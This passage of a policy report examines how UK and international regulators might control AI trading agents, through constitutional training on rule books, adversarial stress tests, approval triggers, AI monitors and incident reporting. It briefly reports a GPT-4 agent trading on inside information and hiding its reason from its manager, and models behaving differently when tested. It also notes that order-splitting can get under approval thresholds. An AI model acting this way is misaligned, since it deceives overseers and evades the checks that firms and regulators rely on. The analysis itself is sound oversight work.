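An owner could instead tell a language-model agent in words to make money without destabilising the market. Experiments by So give some reason to doubt that this would work, since adding a safety objective did little to offset the effect of asking for profit. Agents running on the same model might also interpret the new goal the same way, so they could all buy the same falling share to steady the market and lose money if the bad news behind the fall was true.

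Competition is a further obstacle. Hall pointed out that capital moves towards the traders with the highest returns, so a firm whose agents gave up profit for the public good would tend to lose investors to firms whose agents did not. Regulators could require every firm to include the public good among its agents' goals, but they would then need a way to check that a trained system really pursued it.

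### Training on the rule book

Hall's proposal deals with a narrower omission, the rules a trader must obey while making a profit. He took the method from a 2022 paper in which Anthropic trained a language model to respect a written "constitution". The model reviews its own answers against the constitution's principles, and training moves it towards answers that comply. Hall suggested that regulators or trading venues could require a trading network's constitution to include their rule books.

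He was unsure whether such a requirement was necessary, because managers already have to make their algorithms comply. He also expected each firm to need its own version. A firm would have to update the training whenever it found that the system's behaviour differed from what the regulator intended. It would also have to repeat the earlier training, because a neural network can lose what it has learned when it learns something new, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

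A larger concern is that a system may know a rule and still break it. The GPT-4 agent that traded on inside information and hid the reason from its manager suggests that this can happen. Hall wanted tests to show that a system valued compliance itself rather than "just not getting caught". Such tests are hard to design because a system that only cares about avoiding detection will also follow the rules when it expects to be watched.

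### Adversarial stress tests

An ordinary stress test checks whether a firm would survive a few chosen events, such as a 20% fall in share prices. Hall argued that this is not enough for deep networks, because their behaviour may not change smoothly. An agent that holds its shares after falls of 5% and 10% might sell everything after a fall of 7.3%.

Testers can't try every case. Ten market inputs with ten possible values each give 10 billion combinations. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take about 116 days, and the dangerous case might still lie between two of the tested values. An adversarial test instead searches for dangerous cases. It could start with data from a normal day and repeatedly make whichever small change brings the agent closer to a huge sale.

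Hall wanted these tests to show whether a system's owner would stay solvent and also how the system reacts, including any hidden tendency to amplify shocks. He also wanted firms to test agents together in simulated markets and to repeat the tests, because an agent may change if it forgets earlier training or if other learning agents influence what it learns.

Testing could catch both model failures and specification errors, but only if someone can recognise bad behaviour when the test produces it. Failing to find a dangerous case does not prove that none exists. Breeden also cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. A supervisor could test several firms' agents in one simulated market, but firms would be reluctant to hand over their strategies.

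The Treasury Committee recommended that the Bank and the FCA conduct AI-specific stress tests. In her April letter, Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable and described cyber and operational tests, simulations of herding, and economic scenarios about AI. She did not describe a test of any firm's own trading agents.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, has since made testing central to his approach. The National's *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor* (2026) reports that in September he called for rigorous tests before and after deployment, followed by "credible points of intervention". Popowicz (2026), in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, describes his proposal as a kill switch. Bailey's "points of intervention" could apply to a model, a firm or a whole market, and each would need a different mechanism.

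### The Financial Stability Board's guidance

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published a draft of *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. In June, the FSB (2026) called its 12 practices a "menu" that firms could apply. Four cover firm-wide governance and eight cover the management of AI systems from planning to retirement, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026).

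The draft encouraged firms to limit what agents can do and to require human approval for risky actions, such as transactions above a certain size, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The draft also suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees".

The FSB dropped the comparison between agents and employees from its final text. It instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans and may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", as CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports. This describes the specification problem better, since a manager who treats an agent as an employee may assume that it understands what the instruction leaves out. The FSB also calls for closer human oversight of higher-risk uses and clear, risk-based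 triggers for when an agent should seek approval.

An approval trigger can have gaps, like any other instruction. If an agent needs approval only for orders above $1 million, it can sell $45 million of shares in 50 orders of $900,000 without asking anyone. The trigger would have to cover the total as well as each order, as Citigroup learned from its basket order.

The FSB's draft practices are not binding. The law firm Orrick (2026) says the FSB did not intend them as an international standard or develop them for the risks of frontier AI models, though some would help with those risks. GFMA (2026), an association of financial firms, asked the FSB to keep its approach flexible and opposed turning the practices into prescriptive requirements. Mondaq's *The FSB's Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* predicts that they will still influence supervisors.

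### Accountability without approval of every action

Breeden said that relying on a human to approve all of an agent's actions "is unlikely to be realistic" as finance becomes faster and more autonomous. For example, an agent that sends ten orders a minute would send 5,100 during London's trading day of eight and a half hours, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would need more than 14 hours. Spending less time would make approval a formality, as it was for the Citigroup trader who dismissed hundreds of warnings.

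The FSB's triggers fit this view because they reserve human attention for the riskiest actions. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that, for the rest, the draft expected other AI systems to monitor the agents as their number grew and alert people when behaviour moved outside set limits. AI monitors can keep up with the agents, but one built on the same model as the agent may miss the same mistakes.

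Breeden said that "more sophisticated governance and accountability frameworks" may be needed, but did not describe them. A possible starting point is Hall's argument, made in a speech, that a manager who chooses a complex model over a simpler one is responsible for whatever harm the difference causes. The manager could not excuse a loss by showing that a simplified explanation of the model had predicted something else.

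Under this principle, a manager would be responsible for decisions made before trading starts, such as the agent's objective, its limits and the tests it has passed. Hall also wanted human oversight with a kill switch. Holding managers responsible gives firms a reason to prefer systems they understand, but it works less well for herding. If 100 managers each approve a sensible agent and the agents all sell together, perhaps no single manager's decision caused the crash.

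### Learning from failures and near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused serious harm but did not. Reports of near misses could help because a serious error may follow a smaller one, as happened at Knight and Citigroup. Bailey also wants regulators to learn from the growing number of incidents and near misses as AI systems develop.

Reports would be most useful when many firms share a model. Suppose a flaw causes one strange order at each firm every five years on average. A single firm would probably see no such order in a given year, and might dismiss one if it appeared. If 40 firms reported these orders to the FCA, it would receive about eight reports a year and could notice what the orders had in common.

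Firms first need to notice and record the errors. Wang and Saxena cite a survey by Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells information and software to banks, in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures. Reports would also miss some specification errors, because an agent with a hidden risk of a rare, enormous loss may have no near misses beforehand.

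The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA will introduce new reporting requirements on 18 March 2027. These will show authorities which important outside suppliers firms depend on, according to the Bank's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). That would help a regulator find the firms exposed to a faulty model, but it would not reveal that an agent had misunderstood its instructions. Since July 2026 the Bank has also run a forum in which systemically important firms with access to frontier models share their experiences. The forum may spread warnings among those firms, but they might not hear about an error at a small trading firm.

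### The charge of "wait and see"

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England and the FCA of a "wait-and-see approach" that exposed the public to "potential serious harm", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was prepared for a major AI-related incident. The committee wanted stress tests, and it wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud companies as critical third parties by the end of the year, which would let regulators oversee the services those companies provide to the financial sector.

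Breeden rejected the charge in her April letter. She pointed to the Bank's 2023 principles for managing model risk, its AI surveys, its meetings with firms, and a consortium studying problems such as how AI could speed up contagion in financial markets. She said that existing rules already applied to AI and that the Bank would "not hesitate to act when justified". She acknowledged that the Treasury had not yet designated any company as a critical third party.

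The letter shows that the Bank was doing a good deal of research and supervision, so "wait and see" is unfair if it means inactivity. But the committee was asking for new safeguards, and most of the work Breeden listed gathers information or explains existing rules. By June, she was saying that regulators must keep asking whether technology-neutral rules remained sufficient, since they were not designed for autonomous agents.

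By its meeting on 19 November, the Financial Policy Committee had also become more concerned. It judged that recent incidents, which its record does not name, had shown how difficult it is to align and control agents, both individually and in groups. It expected the risk of agents departing from their developers' and users' intentions to increase as they took on more complex tasks with less human involvement. It called for strong access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, including by the UK's AI Security Institute.

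The record treats these dangers mainly as operational risks, alongside cyber attacks and supplier failures, and its discussion of AI does not propose a trading halt. The committee did not expect to prevent every disruption, and agreed that interventions should be proportionate and help the system contain disruption and recover. Bailey similarly said in September that formal regulation might come later but was not "the right place to start".

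There is a reasonable case for this caution, since few firms let agents trade with broad autonomy, and a halt designed for today's agents might not suit the ones firms eventually use. Delay is harder to justify for data collection. A regulator would need records of agents' normal trading to recognise abnormal trading, and it can't collect those records after a crash.
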